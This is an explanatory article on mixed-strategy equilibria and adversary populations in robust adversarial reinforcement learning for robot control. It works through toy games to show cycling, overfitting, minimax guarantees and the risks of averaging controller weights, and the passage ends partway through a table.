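# Mixed-strategy equilibria and adversary populations in robust control

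## The game between a controller and its disturbances

Robust control is the part of control engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the real system differs from the model used in the design. A robot trained to walk in a simulator may encounter a slippery floor, a heavier payload or a gust of wind, and can then fall within a few steps even if its controller scored very well in the simulator. One remedy comes from reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The controller is trained against a second program, the adversary, which disturbs the robot during training. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

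In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued that an error in the model acts like an extra force. Higher friction than expected, for example, pushes on a foot against its direction of motion. A controller that withstands the worst such forces should therefore withstand the friction too.

Training a controller against adversarial disturbances is a two-player game, and in many games the best strategy is to be unpredictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. The same can be true of a controller and its disturbances, so some researchers have replaced the single adversary with a distribution over adversaries, or a stored population of them, and draw the controller's opponent from it.

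### The controller's task

The usual model of the task without an opponent is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used as a standard test task, the state is a list of 11 numbers, including joint angles and velocities, and the action drives three joints.

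A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general form it maps everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over actions, but most work uses stationary policies, which look only at the current state. In the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network, and the symbol θ stands for its weights. The return of an episode is the total reward with later rewards discounted:

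return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The controller's aim is to maximise the expected return.

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, as Grand-Clément proves, so the controller gains nothing by randomizing. This guarantee no longer holds once a second player can react.

### Adding the adversary

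The two-player version is a zero-sum Markov game, a model that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name of stochastic games. At each step t both players observe the state sₜ. The controller picks an action aₜ and the adversary, at the same moment, picks āₜ. The next state depends on both actions, and so does the reward rₜ, which goes to the controller while the adversary receives −rₜ. With θ for the controller's weights and ω for the adversary's, the expected return is

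h(θ, ω) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, āₜ) ]

and the single-adversary problem is

max over θ of min over ω of h(θ, ω).

For each candidate controller θ, the inner minimum selects the adversary that degrades its performance most. The outer maximum then selects the controller whose worst case is least bad. Pinto and colleagues approach this problem by alternating between improving the controller for some iterations against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed controller.

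The formula doesn't limit how much damage the adversary can do, so the limit must come from the actions available to it. An adversary with unlimited strength can make any task impossible, while setting its strength to zero reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. There are two common ways to set the limit.

Pinto and colleagues let the adversary apply limited forces to body parts that the designer has chosen. It pushes the foot of the Hopper and both feet of Walker2D, a two-legged walker. On HalfCheetah, another planar two-legged robot, it pushes both feet and the torso. On Swimmer, a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, it pushes the centre of the body. In the inverted pendulum task, the controller can only apply a one-dimensional force to keep the pole upright, while the adversary pushes the pole itself in two dimensions. This asymmetry is deliberate. A simulator can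 give the adversary powers that the controller lacks, and the designer can aim those powers at known weak points.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, need less from the designer. In their noisy action robust MDP the adversary chooses from the same set of actions as the controller, and the system executes a blend of the two choices:

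executed action = (1 − α)a + αā

Here α is between 0 and 1. The adversary has no influence at α = 0 and supplies a tenth of every motor command at α = 0.1. The action set must be convex so that a blend of two valid actions is also valid. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses δ for the same weight. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a + αā as the executed action, which does not scale down the controller's action.

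Tessler and colleagues also define the probabilistic action robust MDP, in which the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α. They compare this to a sudden shove, and the blended version to a steady interfering force such as extra weight. In the probabilistic version, the two actions never combine within a step, so the payoff splits into one part for each player and a deterministic optimal policy exists. The payoff does not split this way in the blended version, and the optimal policy may have to be random.

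A game that needs only α covers a limited set of disturbances, because an adversary that acts through the motor commands can imitate only changes in the world that some altered command would also have produced. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that large changes in joint mass or friction fall outside that set, and they treat tests with such changes as out-of-distribution. A controller can therefore be safe against every adversary in its game and still fail when friction drops sharply, as on ice.

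### Two related formulations

The robust Markov decision process puts the uncertainty in the transition probabilities. The designer specifies a set of plausible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the worst member of that set. This can also be read as a game in which an adversary fixes the transition probabilities before the episode starts, while the controller may adapt to what it observes. The difficulty of the problem depends on the shape of the set. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is convex, compact and rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each state can vary independently of the other states, then stationary policies suffice and the problem is equivalent to a stochastic game. For general sets, the optimal policy may need to depend on the history. The probabilistic game of Tessler and colleagues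 is a special case with a rectangular set. It is practical because the user supplies α and never has to write the set down.

Domain randomisation has no opponent at all. The designer lists the quantities that might be wrong in the simulator, such as friction, masses or motor gains, and chooses a distribution over them. Training draws a new set of values for each episode and maximises the average return:

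max over θ of E[ return of θ in simulator ξ ], with ξ drawn from the designer's distribution.

According to *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), Tobin and colleagues popularised domain randomization for perception and Peng and colleagues for dynamics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a later use, in which a robot hand manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube after training with ranges that widened as the policy improved. The ranges are hard to choose because, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a narrow distribution can miss the conditions of deployment and an overly broad one wastes capacity. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a weak guarantee, a bound on the loss in transfer that grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators. Because the objective is an average, a policy can also sacrifice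 performance on a few hard simulators to do better on easy ones. EPOpt (2017) moves partway towards a worst-case objective by training only on the worst-performing fraction of the sampled simulators. The adversarial game replaces the sampled simulators with a learned opponent.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

In the game between controller and adversary, a pure strategy is one fixed policy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies: the player draws one policy from it before the episode begins and keeps that policy until the end. A best response is the policy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player gains by deviating alone. For pure strategies θ* and ω* the condition is

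h(θ, ω*) ≤ h(θ*, ω*) ≤ h(θ*, ω) for every θ and ω.

Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, where an action is a number between −1 and 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, a controller that plays a against an adversary that plays b receives (0.9a + 0.1b)². Suppose the controller settles on a = 1. The adversary's best response is b = −1, which reduces the reward to 0.8² = 0.64. The controller then does better with a = −1, for a reward of 1, and the adversary in turn does better with b = 1. There is no pair of fixed actions in which each is a best response to the other, which is one way that training against a single adversary can cycle.

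If the controller chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, its average reward against any b is 0.81 + 0.01b², which the adversary minimises by choosing b = 0. Against b = 0, the controller can get at most 0.81, so these strategies form an equilibrium. Randomising raises the controller's worst-case average reward from 0.64 to 0.81.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses, each against the other's current strategy. One player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so the current return cancels out of the sum and leaves

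exploitability = (best return any controller gets against the current adversary strategy) − (lowest return any adversary forces on the current controller strategy).

For the pair a = 1, b = −1 this is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. For the coin-tossing controller against b = 0 it is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, as it must be at an equilibrium.

The mixed version of the training problem replaces the weights θ and ω with distributions p and q over weights:

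max over p of min over q of E[ h(θ, ω) ], with θ drawn from p and ω drawn from q.

Vinitsky and colleagues call the mixed problem the most general form of the minimax problem and observe that researchers in robust reinforcement learning had mostly solved the fixed-policy version instead. The simplest kind of distribution q over adversaries is an adversary population, a finite list of adversaries ω₁, …, ωₙ with a probability of drawing each. A solution of the mixed problem guarantees the controller a minimum expected return against every adversary in the class.

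### Why random actions do not make a strategy mixed

Many neural-network policies in continuous control are random. The network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the action is a sample from it. Such a policy is still a pure strategy rather than a mixed one, because it redraws its noise at every step.

Drawing the adversary's action at every step is the same as drawing its policy once per episode in the one-state example, which has only one step, but the two differ greatly over a long episode. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is deterministic, the robot learns to lean against a wind whose direction it can predict. A Gaussian adversary with little noise has the same weakness, and with a lot of noise its gusts largely cancel. Suppose the wind pushes with one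 unit per step for 100 steps. If a coin flip sets the direction at each step, the net push is typically about 10 units. If a single flip sets the direction for the whole episode, the net push is always 100 units, and the robot cannot predict which side it will come from. Only this second adversary, a mixed strategy over two simple policies, trains the robot for a strong and persistent wind from an unknown direction.

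In an example from Grand-Clément, the same confusion makes a controller fail. The controller's first action, 1 or 2, determines which of two rooms it enters. In either room, repeating that action reaches the goal and switching to the other leads to a dead end. A policy that always plays the same action therefore always reaches the goal, and so does a controller that picks one of the two such policies at random at the start. A controller that instead averages the two policies state by state chooses either action with equal probability in each room, so it reaches a dead end half the time.

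However, a variant of Kuhn's theorem, which Grand-Clément also presents, establishes that random choices that may depend on the whole history are as expressive as a probability distribution over entire trajectories. A wind policy that could remember its first gust could therefore keep blowing the same way without an outside coin. The policies that Pinto and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues train have no such memory, because they choose each action from the current state alone. Gaussian noise is a further restriction. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot give two opposite actions equal probability density without giving every action between them a higher density. It therefore cannot represent the coin toss between 1 and −1 that solves the one-state game.

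## How training against a single adversary fails

A robot walks along a straight line in a crosswind. The controller chooses a sideways push u, which can be any number, and the adversary chooses the wind w, a number between −1 and 1. Neither player sees the other's choice in advance, and the return is

return = −(u + w)²

The controller does best when its push cancels the wind, and the adversary does best when push and wind point the same way. The game is small enough to solve by hand and has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so it shows what can happen when a training method looks for one.

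### Solving the wind game

Suppose the controller commits to a push u and the adversary then answers. The worst wind blows in the direction of u at full strength, for a return of −(|u| + 1)². The controller limits the damage by choosing u = 0, so

max over u of min over w = −1.

If the adversary commits first, the controller answers any wind w with u = −w and gets 0, so

min over w of max over u = 0.

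The gap between the two numbers rules out a pure equilibrium. If u and w formed one, w would be the worst wind for u, so the return would be at most −1. But u would also be the best response to w, so the return would be 0.

Now let the adversary toss a fair coin between w = 1 and w = −1. Against a push u the expected return is

−½(u + 1)² − ½(u − 1)² = −(u² + 1)

and the controller maximises this with u = 0. Against u = 0 the return is −w², and no wind does more harm than 1 or −1. Neither player gains by deviating, so u = 0 against the coin toss is a mixed equilibrium with value −1.

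Only the adversary has to randomise here, whereas in the squared-action game of Tessler and colleagues the controller randomises. For every adversary weight α, they computed the gap between the best return that a fixed action can guarantee and the min-max value. Up to α = 0.5, these are (1 − 2α)² and (1 − α)². At α = 1/3 they are 1/9 and 4/9, so a controller restricted to fixed actions loses three quarters of the min-max value.

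Pinto and colleagues write the optimal return of their game as both the max-min and the min-max. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for games with finitely many states and actions. The equality holds if both players can randomise freely, but it guarantees nothing about a training method that keeps one restricted policy per player.

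### Cycling

The alternating updates of Pinto and colleagues are a common way to train against one adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the same scheme for adversaries that disturb what the controller observes, and notes that it takes twice as many training steps. In the wind game, suppose each phase runs until the player being updated finds its best response. Starting from a wind of 1, training goes as follows.

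| Player that moves | u | w | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversary | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Controller | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Adversary | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Controller | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row repeats the first, so the policies cycle through the same sequence forever. The return jumps between 0 and −4, and the controller never uses u = 0, the only push that guarantees −1.

Alternation doesn't always do this. Expanding the return gives

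−(u + w)² = −u² − w² − 2uw

and the trouble comes from the last term. If the return were only −u² − w², the controller's best push would be 0 whatever the wind did, and alternation would finish after one round. The payoff splits in this way in the probabilistic game of Tessler and colleagues, where the adversary's action sometimes replaces the controller's. They proved that an alternating scheme converges there. At each round the controller solves its task against the current adversary, and the adversary moves a fraction η of the way towards its best one-step reply. The distance to the equilibrium value then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − η + γη per round, where γ is the discount factor. For the blended game, whose payoff does not split, they use the same scheme as a heuristic without a proof.

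### Overfitting

Neural networks rarely jump to a full best response. Training moves their weights a little at a time along the gradient of the return, uphill for the controller and downhill for the adversary. If both players of the wind game do this simultaneously and at equal rates, then

- u changes at the rate −2(u + w), and
- w changes at the rate +2(u + w).

The two changes cancel, so the sum u + w stays constant until the wind reaches a bound. If training starts at u = 0.5 and w = 0, the return is −0.25. The push then falls and the wind rises at the same speed, so the return stays at −0.25 until w = 1 and u = −0.5. The wind can't rise any further, but the push keeps falling until u = −1, and the return climbs to 0. Both gradients are now zero, so training stops. If the sum starts out negative, training stops at u = 1 and w = −1 instead.

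The controller from this run is still vulnerable to other winds, even though the training log shows the return rising to the best possible value and staying there. If an engineer freezes the controller at u = −1 and trains a new adversary from any starting wind other than w = 1, the new adversary moves to w = −1 and lowers the return to −4. The original adversary stays at w = 1 because, against u = −1, the return is −(w − 1)², which has its maximum there. The gradient at that point is zero, so gradient descent does not move the adversary.

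This is overfitting, where the controller does well against the adversary it trained with and badly against others that the same game allows. Cycling shows up in the training record as returns that keep jumping, but overfitting doesn't show up there, so detecting it requires testing the controller against a new opponent. Exploitability doesn't distinguish cycling from overfitting, since it equals 4 in every row of the table above and also at the point where gradient play stops.

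The stability of the stopping point depends on the learning rates. At equal rates, if noise carries u slightly past −1, u + w turns negative, the wind drifts to its other bound and the controller moves in response. The stopping point is more stable when the controller learns twice as fast as its adversary. From the same start, training then stops at u = −0.5 and w = 0.5, and after a small nudge the pair settles at a nearby point where u = −w. A new adversary can still force −2.25 against u = −0.5.

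Researchers have found such resting points in much wider classes of games. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) shows that gradient play in zero-sum games can be drawn to points that are not Nash equilibria, and Kamalaruban and colleagues built polynomial games in which it gets stuck. This problem does not arise in concave or monotone games, where every Nash equilibrium attracts gradient play and no other resting points exist. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) credits this result to Rosen (1965). The wind game is outside this class because its return is concave in w and the adversary is trying to minimise it. A return computed through two neural networks doesn't have the required structure either.

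Gradient play can also cycle. If the return were only the cross term −2uw, u would change at the rate −2w and w at the rate +2u, so the pair would circle the equilibrium at (0, 0). With finite steps of size η, the squared radius grows by a factor of 1 + 4η² per step, and the pair spirals outwards until the wind hits its bound. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, proved that both failures occur within one family of games, in which each player sets the parameters of a smooth function and the outputs of the two functions are played against each other in a simple matrix game. Depending on the game and the starting point, gradient play either keeps returning close to earlier positions or gets stuck at points that do not solve the matrix game. The second outcome can happen from a whole region of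 starting points.

### Signs of both failures in robot training

Reports from robot training are consistent with this account, although they seldom separate the two failures. Tessler and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 controller updates for each adversary update on the Hopper. In the blended game, slight changes in the settings could change performance radically, and they could not work out how the parameters affected it. The probabilistic game behaved more steadily, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that it shouldn't matter which player gets the extra updates in the probabilistic game, but giving them to the adversary made the controller worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the controller had received fewer updates, or that a quickly converging adversary had led it to a poor solution, but final scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

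*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem close to the stopping point in the wind game. It argues that an attacker trained in a zero-sum game may stop getting stronger, and that the controller then overfits to a weak attacker. A controller can also recognise an attacker that disturbs every step, and may then learn a generally defensive way of moving without fixing its real weaknesses. The paper's own attacker is penalised for each step on which it attacks, so it saves its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable. The resulting controllers were tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot.

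Some training runs go badly without either of these failures. Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 50,000 training steps of a simulated walker. In many of the states, the walker had nearly collapsed, with its torso low and almost no forward speed, and the controller could learn little from them. Making the adversary weaker when the walker was already in danger raised returns. The adversary's strength causes this problem, so adding more adversaries of the same strength would not obviously remove it.

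### Why a noisy adversary does not help

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south and plays the wind game over a whole episode. Once it has learned to lean against one fixed wind, it keeps leaning when the wind is gone and may become unstable.

Gaussian noise in the adversary's actions does not prevent this, and the wind game shows how little the noise changes. Stretch the game over T steps. The controller sets one push u for the episode, the wind blows with strength wₜ at step t, and the return is minus the square of the average of u + wₜ. This penalises how far the robot has drifted. Now let the adversary redraw its wind at every step from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The expected return is

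−(u + μ)² − σ²/T.

The first term is the original wind game, with the mean μ in place of w. The second term is all that the noise contributes. If the adversary clips its gusts to the range from −1 to 1, their variance is at most 1, so over 100 steps the noise adds at most 0.01 to the controller's loss. The controller can cancel the mean and ignore the noise. Training against this adversary can therefore cycle or overfit just as it does against a fixed wind.

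If the adversary tosses a single coin for the whole episode, the controller's expected payoff is −(u² + 1) regardless of the episode's length, so the controller can get at most −1. Clipped gusts with a fixed mean cannot enforce that limit over a long episode.

There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to real robots. First, the claim that a Gaussian adversary cannot represent a persistent wind is too strong in general. The mean of its policy can depend on the state, and the state can carry a trace of earlier gusts. An adversary that blows north whenever the robot is north of its line, and south otherwise, turns one random gust into a persistent wind without a coin flip, though only until the controller corrects the drift. Second, the controller can react. A robot that detects drift can steer against the wind within a few steps, so a wind from an unknown side does less harm than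 the value of −1 suggests. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how exploitable a controller remains after training against a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues found such controllers highly exploitable by new adversaries.

### Older results on cycles

In the table above, each player answers only the opponent's latest move. In 1949 George Brown proposed a rule called fictitious play, in which each player best responds to all of the opponent's past moves. In the wind game, the controller following this rule cancels the average of all past winds. Its pushes, again starting from a wind of 1, are −1, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/3, 1/7 and 0. They later reach −1/3 and turn back, and the swings shrink towards u = 0.

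Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average payoffs under fictitious play converge to the value of the game in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that her bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the number of strategies. Whether fictitious play also converges in more general games remained open until 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a three-by-three non-zero-sum game, related to rock-paper-scissors, in which it never reaches the equilibrium.

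The two results differ in how fast the runs of repeated moves grow. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, the players still cycle. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) shows that they play one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. Each run is only two moves longer than the last, so it makes up a shrinking share of all moves, and the frequencies approach a third each. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320. In Shapley's game the runs grow exponentially, so each new run is long enough to upset the averages again. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) ran that game for a million rounds, and the first player's frequencies ended at 0.39, 0.06 and 0.55, whereas the equilibrium is a third each. Play did converge to equilibrium from about a third of 100,000 random starting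 points, but *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) calls convergence to the cycle surprisingly robust across later work.

The game between a controller and its adversary is zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem is more relevant than Shapley's example, which is not evidence that robust training must fail. However, the theorem concerns averages over the whole history, while ordinary single-adversary training keeps only each player's latest policy. The theorem also assumes finitely many strategies and exact best responses, while a neural network has a continuum of policies and finds only approximate best responses. Even the averages may not converge to a single strategy. Moon (2026) proved that when a player's equilibrium strategies are all fully mixed and form a set of positive measure, a player who starts outside the set never converges to any single point in it.

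Some proposed fixes no longer use a zero-sum game. Zhang and colleagues describe their training as a non-zero-sum game, and Wu and colleagues penalise the adversary for dangerous states without adding the same amount to the controller's reward. These changes may well help in practice, but Robinson's guarantee no longer applies, and cycles like those Shapley described become possible.

### Games without a best player

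*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) attributes cycling to the structure of the game. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating and the payoff between two agents is the difference in their ratings. In such a game, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent also does better against every other opponent. In a cyclic game, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others, so no agent is better overall. The paper proves that every game of the type it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

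The disc game is a standard cyclic example. An agent is a point on a disc, and the payoff to (a, b) against (c, d) is ad − bc. The best reply to any opponent on the rim lies a quarter-turn clockwise from it, so an agent that starts on the rim and always trains to beat its previous version returns to its starting point after four rounds. Only the centre cannot be beaten, because it ties with every opponent.

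The theorem covers symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same set of agents. A controller cannot take the adversary's place, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. It does apply after a standard trick: let an agent be a pair (u, w), a push and a wind, and let two agents meet twice, swapping roles. The payoff to (u, w) against (u′, w′) is the return of the first agent's push in the second agent's wind, minus the return of the second agent's push in the first agent's wind. For the wind game this works out as

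(w² − u²) − (w′² − u′²) − 2(uw′ − wu′).

The first two brackets are a difference in ratings, which favours small pushes and strong winds. The last term is the disc game, multiplied by −2. The wind game therefore rewards real improvement, but it also has a rock-paper-scissors component that makes the best push depend on the current wind.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested training against the latest opponent in two resource-allocation games with strong cycles. The final agent did worse than the output of all three methods that keep a population. When they kept every agent produced during training, the gap narrowed in one game, and in the other the collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. In that second game, much of the method's weakness therefore came from discarding earlier agents.

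## What a mixed equilibrium guarantees the controller

In the wind game, the push u = 0 earns at least −1 whichever way the wind blows. This push is the controller's half of an equilibrium, and in any zero-sum game the controller's half guarantees a minimum payoff. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on what the adversary can observe and on what the engineer installs on the robot.

### The minimax theorem

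John von Neumann proved in 1928 that two-player zero-sum games have equilibria in mixed strategies, as *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) recounts. His theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies, but a player choosing the weights of a neural network has infinitely many, because weights vary continuously. Irving Glicksberg later extended the result to infinite strategy sets. In the form given in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2026), his theorem requires finitely many players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. A set of weight vectors is compact if it is closed and bounded.

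Write h(p, ω) for the average return when the controller draws θ from the distribution p and the adversary plays ω, and h(θ, q) and h(p, q) in the same way. If the two sets of weights are compact and h is continuous, there is a number v, the value of the game, with

max over p of min over q of h(p, q) = min over q of max over p of h(p, q) = v.

The equality follows from the existence of an equilibrium (p\*, q\*). Let v be its average return. The adversary can't lower the return by deviating, so

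h(p\*, ω) ≥ v for every adversary ω in the class.

At a mixed equilibrium, the adversary can't lower the expected return by deviating, so the controller is guaranteed at least the equilibrium value v. The controller can't raise the return by deviating either, so h(θ, q\*) ≤ v for every θ. Every distribution over controllers therefore gets at most v against q\*, and none can guarantee more.

Training never reaches an exact equilibrium, but an approximate one still gives a lower bound on the controller's return. The exploitability of a pair (p, q) is the gap between the best controller's return against q and the lowest return any adversary can force on p. The best controller's return against q is at least v, so if the exploitability is ε, p guarantees at least v − ε.

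In a zero-sum game, an adversary that deviates from q\*, whether deliberately or by mistake, leaves the controller with v or better. Equilibria of other games lack this guarantee. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) gives an example in which two players with their own costs jointly control a system whose state would otherwise grow by 5% per step. At their Nash equilibrium, the state shrinks by about 2% per step, so a small change in either player's policy can make it grow again.

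Neural networks do not automatically meet the theorem's conditions. Their weights have no natural bound, so the designer has to impose one. The push in the wind game is also unbounded, but this is harmless because a push beyond −1 or 1 always does worse than the nearer of the two. The return can also be discontinuous in the network's weights. If a simulator ends the episode when the robot falls, a tiny change in the weights of a deterministic policy can turn a completed walk into a fall and make the return jump. Gaussian noise in the actions smooths out the jump, because the same change in the weights then only slightly alters the probability of falling.

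### Passing an obstacle

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right while a gust hits one side. The robot loses 1 if it meets the gust and nothing if it doesn't. It can also drive straight into the obstacle and lose 10.

| Robot | Gust on the left | Gust on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Passes left | −1 | 0 |
| Passes right | 0 | −1 |
| Drives straight on | −10 | −10 |

A controller that always passes on the same side guarantees only −1. If it passes left with probability x and right otherwise, it averages −x against a gust on the left and −(1 − x) against one on the right. The lower of these averages is highest at x = ½, which guarantees the controller an average of −½. In equilibrium, the gust is also equally likely to be on either side, so no route averages better than −½ against it.

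That −½ is an average over the controller's own coin toss. Against a gust that always hits the left, half the trips score −1 and half score 0. The average is the relevant number for a delivery robot that makes thousands of trips, but for a robot that the first gust might destroy, the guarantee amounts to an even chance of survival. An engineer who cares only about the worst possible trip gains nothing from randomising, because the gust can hit whichever side the robot takes.

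The adversary must also choose without knowing how the coin landed. If the gust could depend on the robot's side, it could hit the robot every time, and the guarantee would fall back to −1. Friction and weather don't respond to the robot's draw, so they easily meet this condition. A human attacker might watch the robot, and would learn its side within a few trips if the robot had drawn it only once, at the factory. Against such an attacker, the robot needs a fresh draw for every episode.

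Randomising helps only if the adversary has to commit to a gust before the robot's choice shows, and a trained adversary may not have to. The robot has to turn left some time before it reaches the obstacle, and its position then reveals its choice. The adversaries of Pinto and colleagues and of Tessler and colleagues observe the state at every step. If such an adversary can still move the gust after the robot has turned, its class includes the policy "blow on whichever side the robot is on", which holds every controller to −1. The minimax theorem still holds, but the value of the game is now −1 and the coin toss is no better than always passing left.

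Finally, the guarantee covers only the adversaries in the game, which Vinitsky and colleagues call "the specified set of perturbations". If a gust can hit both sides at once, every route loses at least 1. A finite population that stands in for a larger class may also omit the worst adversaries. If it contains only left-hand gusts, the best controller passes right and appears to guarantee 0, but its true worst case is −1. Such an error always overstates the guarantee, because the worst member of a subset is never worse than the worst member of the whole class.

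### What to install on the robot

Suppose training has produced a list of controllers with a probability for each. The engineer can install the whole list and let the robot draw one controller from it before each episode. It is simpler to install just one controller from the list, or to average their weights into a single network. For the obstacle, the worst-case return is −½ when the robot draws from the list, −1 with one controller, and −10 with the averaged network.

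The controller that always passes left shows how a training record can mislead here. Against the coin-tossing gust it averages −½, exactly the value of the game, so it looks as good as the mixture. But it was the gust's coin toss that produced this average, and a real gust may always come from the left. In general, when the controller is a single fixed policy θ, it doesn't matter whether the adversary may randomise. An average over adversaries is never lower than the return against the worst of them, so

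max over θ of min over q of h(θ, q) = max over θ of min over ω of h(θ, ω).

The right-hand side is again the single-adversary problem. This limits methods that train one controller against many adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues do. The population can help training find the controller with the best worst case, for instance by keeping it from specializing against one particular disturbance, but it can't raise that worst case above what a single policy of the given kind can achieve.

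Averaging the weights is riskier. If the steering command is proportional to the weights, the average of "full left" and "full right" is "straight on", and the robot hits the obstacle. In a deep network, averaging the weights doesn't even average the commands, so two networks that act identically can average to a useless one. For example, if a network turns an input x into the output b·tanh(cx), the weights b = c = 1 and b = c = −1 give the same controller, because the two sign changes cancel, but their average, b = c = 0, outputs zero for every input. Averaging nearby weights from a single training run is less dangerous, because a return that is continuous in the weights changes little over a short enough distance.

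There is one case in which averaging is safe. If the return is concave in θ for every adversary, then by Jensen's inequality the average weights θ̄ satisfy

h(θ̄, ω) ≥ h(p\*, ω) ≥ v for every ω,

and the single network inherits the whole guarantee. The wind game is of this type. The pushes −1 and 1 are each exploitable, but their average is u = 0, the best push there is. The return of a neural-network controller isn't concave in its weights in general, so the inequality gives no assurance there.

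The method of Kamalaruban and colleagues ends with one averaged weight vector for the controller, so this warning applies to it. They don't claim that the averaged controller has the mixture's guarantee. They present sampling from a mixed equilibrium as a way to make training more stable, and explicitly leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a more meaningful goal than a pure one.

### When a single policy is enough

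In some games, neither player needs to mix because a pure equilibrium exists. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states two classical existence theorems. A mixed equilibrium exists if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. If the sets are also convex and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, a pure equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, this concavity condition requires the return to be concave in the controller's choice and convex in the adversary's.

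The wind game meets the condition on the controller's side and fails it on the adversary's, since −(u + w)² is concave in w as well. Charging the adversary for strong winds can repair this. Add a penalty with weight λ² (most control texts write γ²), so that

return = −(u + w)² + λ²w² = −u² − 2uw + (λ² − 1)w².

The adversary still minimises the return, which now includes an added term λ²w². The coefficient of w² changes sign at λ = 1. When λ < 1, the best reply to u = 0 is still a full-strength wind from either side, and the equilibrium is still u = 0 against a coin toss between the two, with value λ² − 1. When λ > 1, the return is convex in w, the best reply to u = 0 is no wind, and u = 0, w = 0 is a pure equilibrium with value 0.

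This is the simplest form of a threshold from H-infinity control, a classical method for designing controllers against worst-case disturbances. As Velasevic and colleagues describe it, H-infinity control is a zero-sum game in which only a penalty on the size of the disturbance restrains the adversary. If the wind in the example has no bounds either, then for λ < 1 the adversary can drive the return down without limit. For λ ≥ 1 the push u = 0 ensures that

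(u + w)² ≤ λ²w² for every w.

The squared drift is thus at most λ² times the squared wind, for winds of any strength. A bounded game, by contrast, guarantees a fixed minimum performance, but only for winds inside the bounds.

The threshold rises when disturbances can accumulate. Velasevic and colleagues study linear systems in which the players commit to their inputs in advance. They require the curvature of the penalty to exceed a sum of terms, one of which grows with the square of the system's gain from disturbances to states. In the wind game, their condition reduces to 2λ² > 2. If the wind instead blows for T steps and the return depends on the total drift, the effects of a steady wind add up. The threshold for a controller that commits in advance is then λ = √T, so λ has to exceed 10 for 100 steps. The threshold is lower for a controller that can react to the drift.

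A pure equilibrium can exist and still be hard to reach. Suppose the two players again take turns, each playing a full best response. The controller answers a wind w with u = −w, and the adversary answers u with w = u/(λ² − 1), unless a bound prevents this. One round therefore multiplies the wind by −1/(λ² − 1), which shrinks it only if λ > √2.

| λ | Equilibrium | Value | Alternating best responses from w = 1 |
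|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | u = 0, wind tosses a coin between −1 and 1 | −0.75 | Cycle between the bounds |
| 1.2 | u = 0, w = 0 | 0 | Cycle between the bounds |
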